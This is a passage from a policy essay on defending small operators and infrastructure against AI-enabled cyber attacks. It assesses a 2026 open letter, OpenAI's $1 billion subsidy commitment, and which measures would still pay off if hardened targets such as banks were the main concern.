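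If Murphy and Stone are right that even today's best practice is too slow, public programmes should aim for faster fixes and for software that can withstand an attack before a fix exists. Paying to replace an old system serves that aim better than paying someone to patch it every month.

Meserole does not recommend particular policies because the Frontier Model Forum has a rule against lobbying. But he shares the concern about small operators in water, energy, health care and local government. He would build on existing channels for sharing information because new institutions take longer to set up.

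### The August appeal and the money that followed

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 companies published an open letter calling for urgent work on cyber defence (Coker, 2026, *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*). The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses first and to use cheaper AI models for most of the work. It asks governments to fund essential services that lack staff or money, and AI companies to provide access, training and "significant funding".

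A week later OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support. It hopes defenders will use most of this within six months. Priority groups include water and electricity companies, local governments, community banks and charities. The commitment includes a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares security information and services among thousands of American public bodies. Later in September, OpenAI offered Ukraine's government access to Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure.

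A billion dollars divided among the roughly 90,000 local governments in the United States would give each about $11,000 and leave nothing for banks, charities or other countries. Much of the commitment is access to OpenAI's own products, which may cost the company less than the stated value and cannot be used to pay a town's technician. When the subsidy ends, some recipients will presumably start paying for the products and others will lose access.

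OpenAI seems aware of part of this problem, since it writes that access is useful only with training and support. The letter suggests measuring progress by how many organisations are protected, how fast they contain attacks and whether repairs work. OpenAI's September announcement mostly gives the amount of money and the number of participants. If the published results of the pilot with MS-ISAC include the measures suggested in the letter, governments will be much better able to decide whether to pay for something similar.

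### If hardened targets proved the greater concern

Several of these measures would be worth keeping even if the main danger were attacks on well-defended organisations such as banks. Finding and fixing flaws in common browsers and operating systems protects banks as well as small firms. Early access to AI models might even be more valuable to banks, because they have staff who can use the models directly and install patches quickly.

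Secure defaults would add less protection at a bank that already requires a second factor to log in. They would still help with systems that large organisations forget, like the one at Equifax, and with small suppliers whose logins give access to a larger customer's network. Helping water and electricity companies would also remain worthwhile, because many are poorly defended and an attacker who wants to disrupt a city may value them as much as a hardened target.

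Coaching and insurers' scans for ordinary small firms have a weaker link to large attacks, so they would have to be justified by how much they reduce existing crime. If small British firms lose $1.3 billion a year, the lower of the two estimates from insurers' figures, a programme that cut losses by 10 per cent would save each firm about $93 a year on average. Automatic updates and default settings could cost less than that. A personal coach for every firm would cost more, so it would be worthwhile only if it also brought large benefits to other people.

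The case for testing open models before release is stronger for governments that worry most about hardened targets. Attackers can already download models that are good enough to attack many neglected systems, and no new rule can take those back. But Kimi K3 was still far behind the best closed models at attacking hardened software, so testing could still catch a more dangerous open model before anybody can download it.
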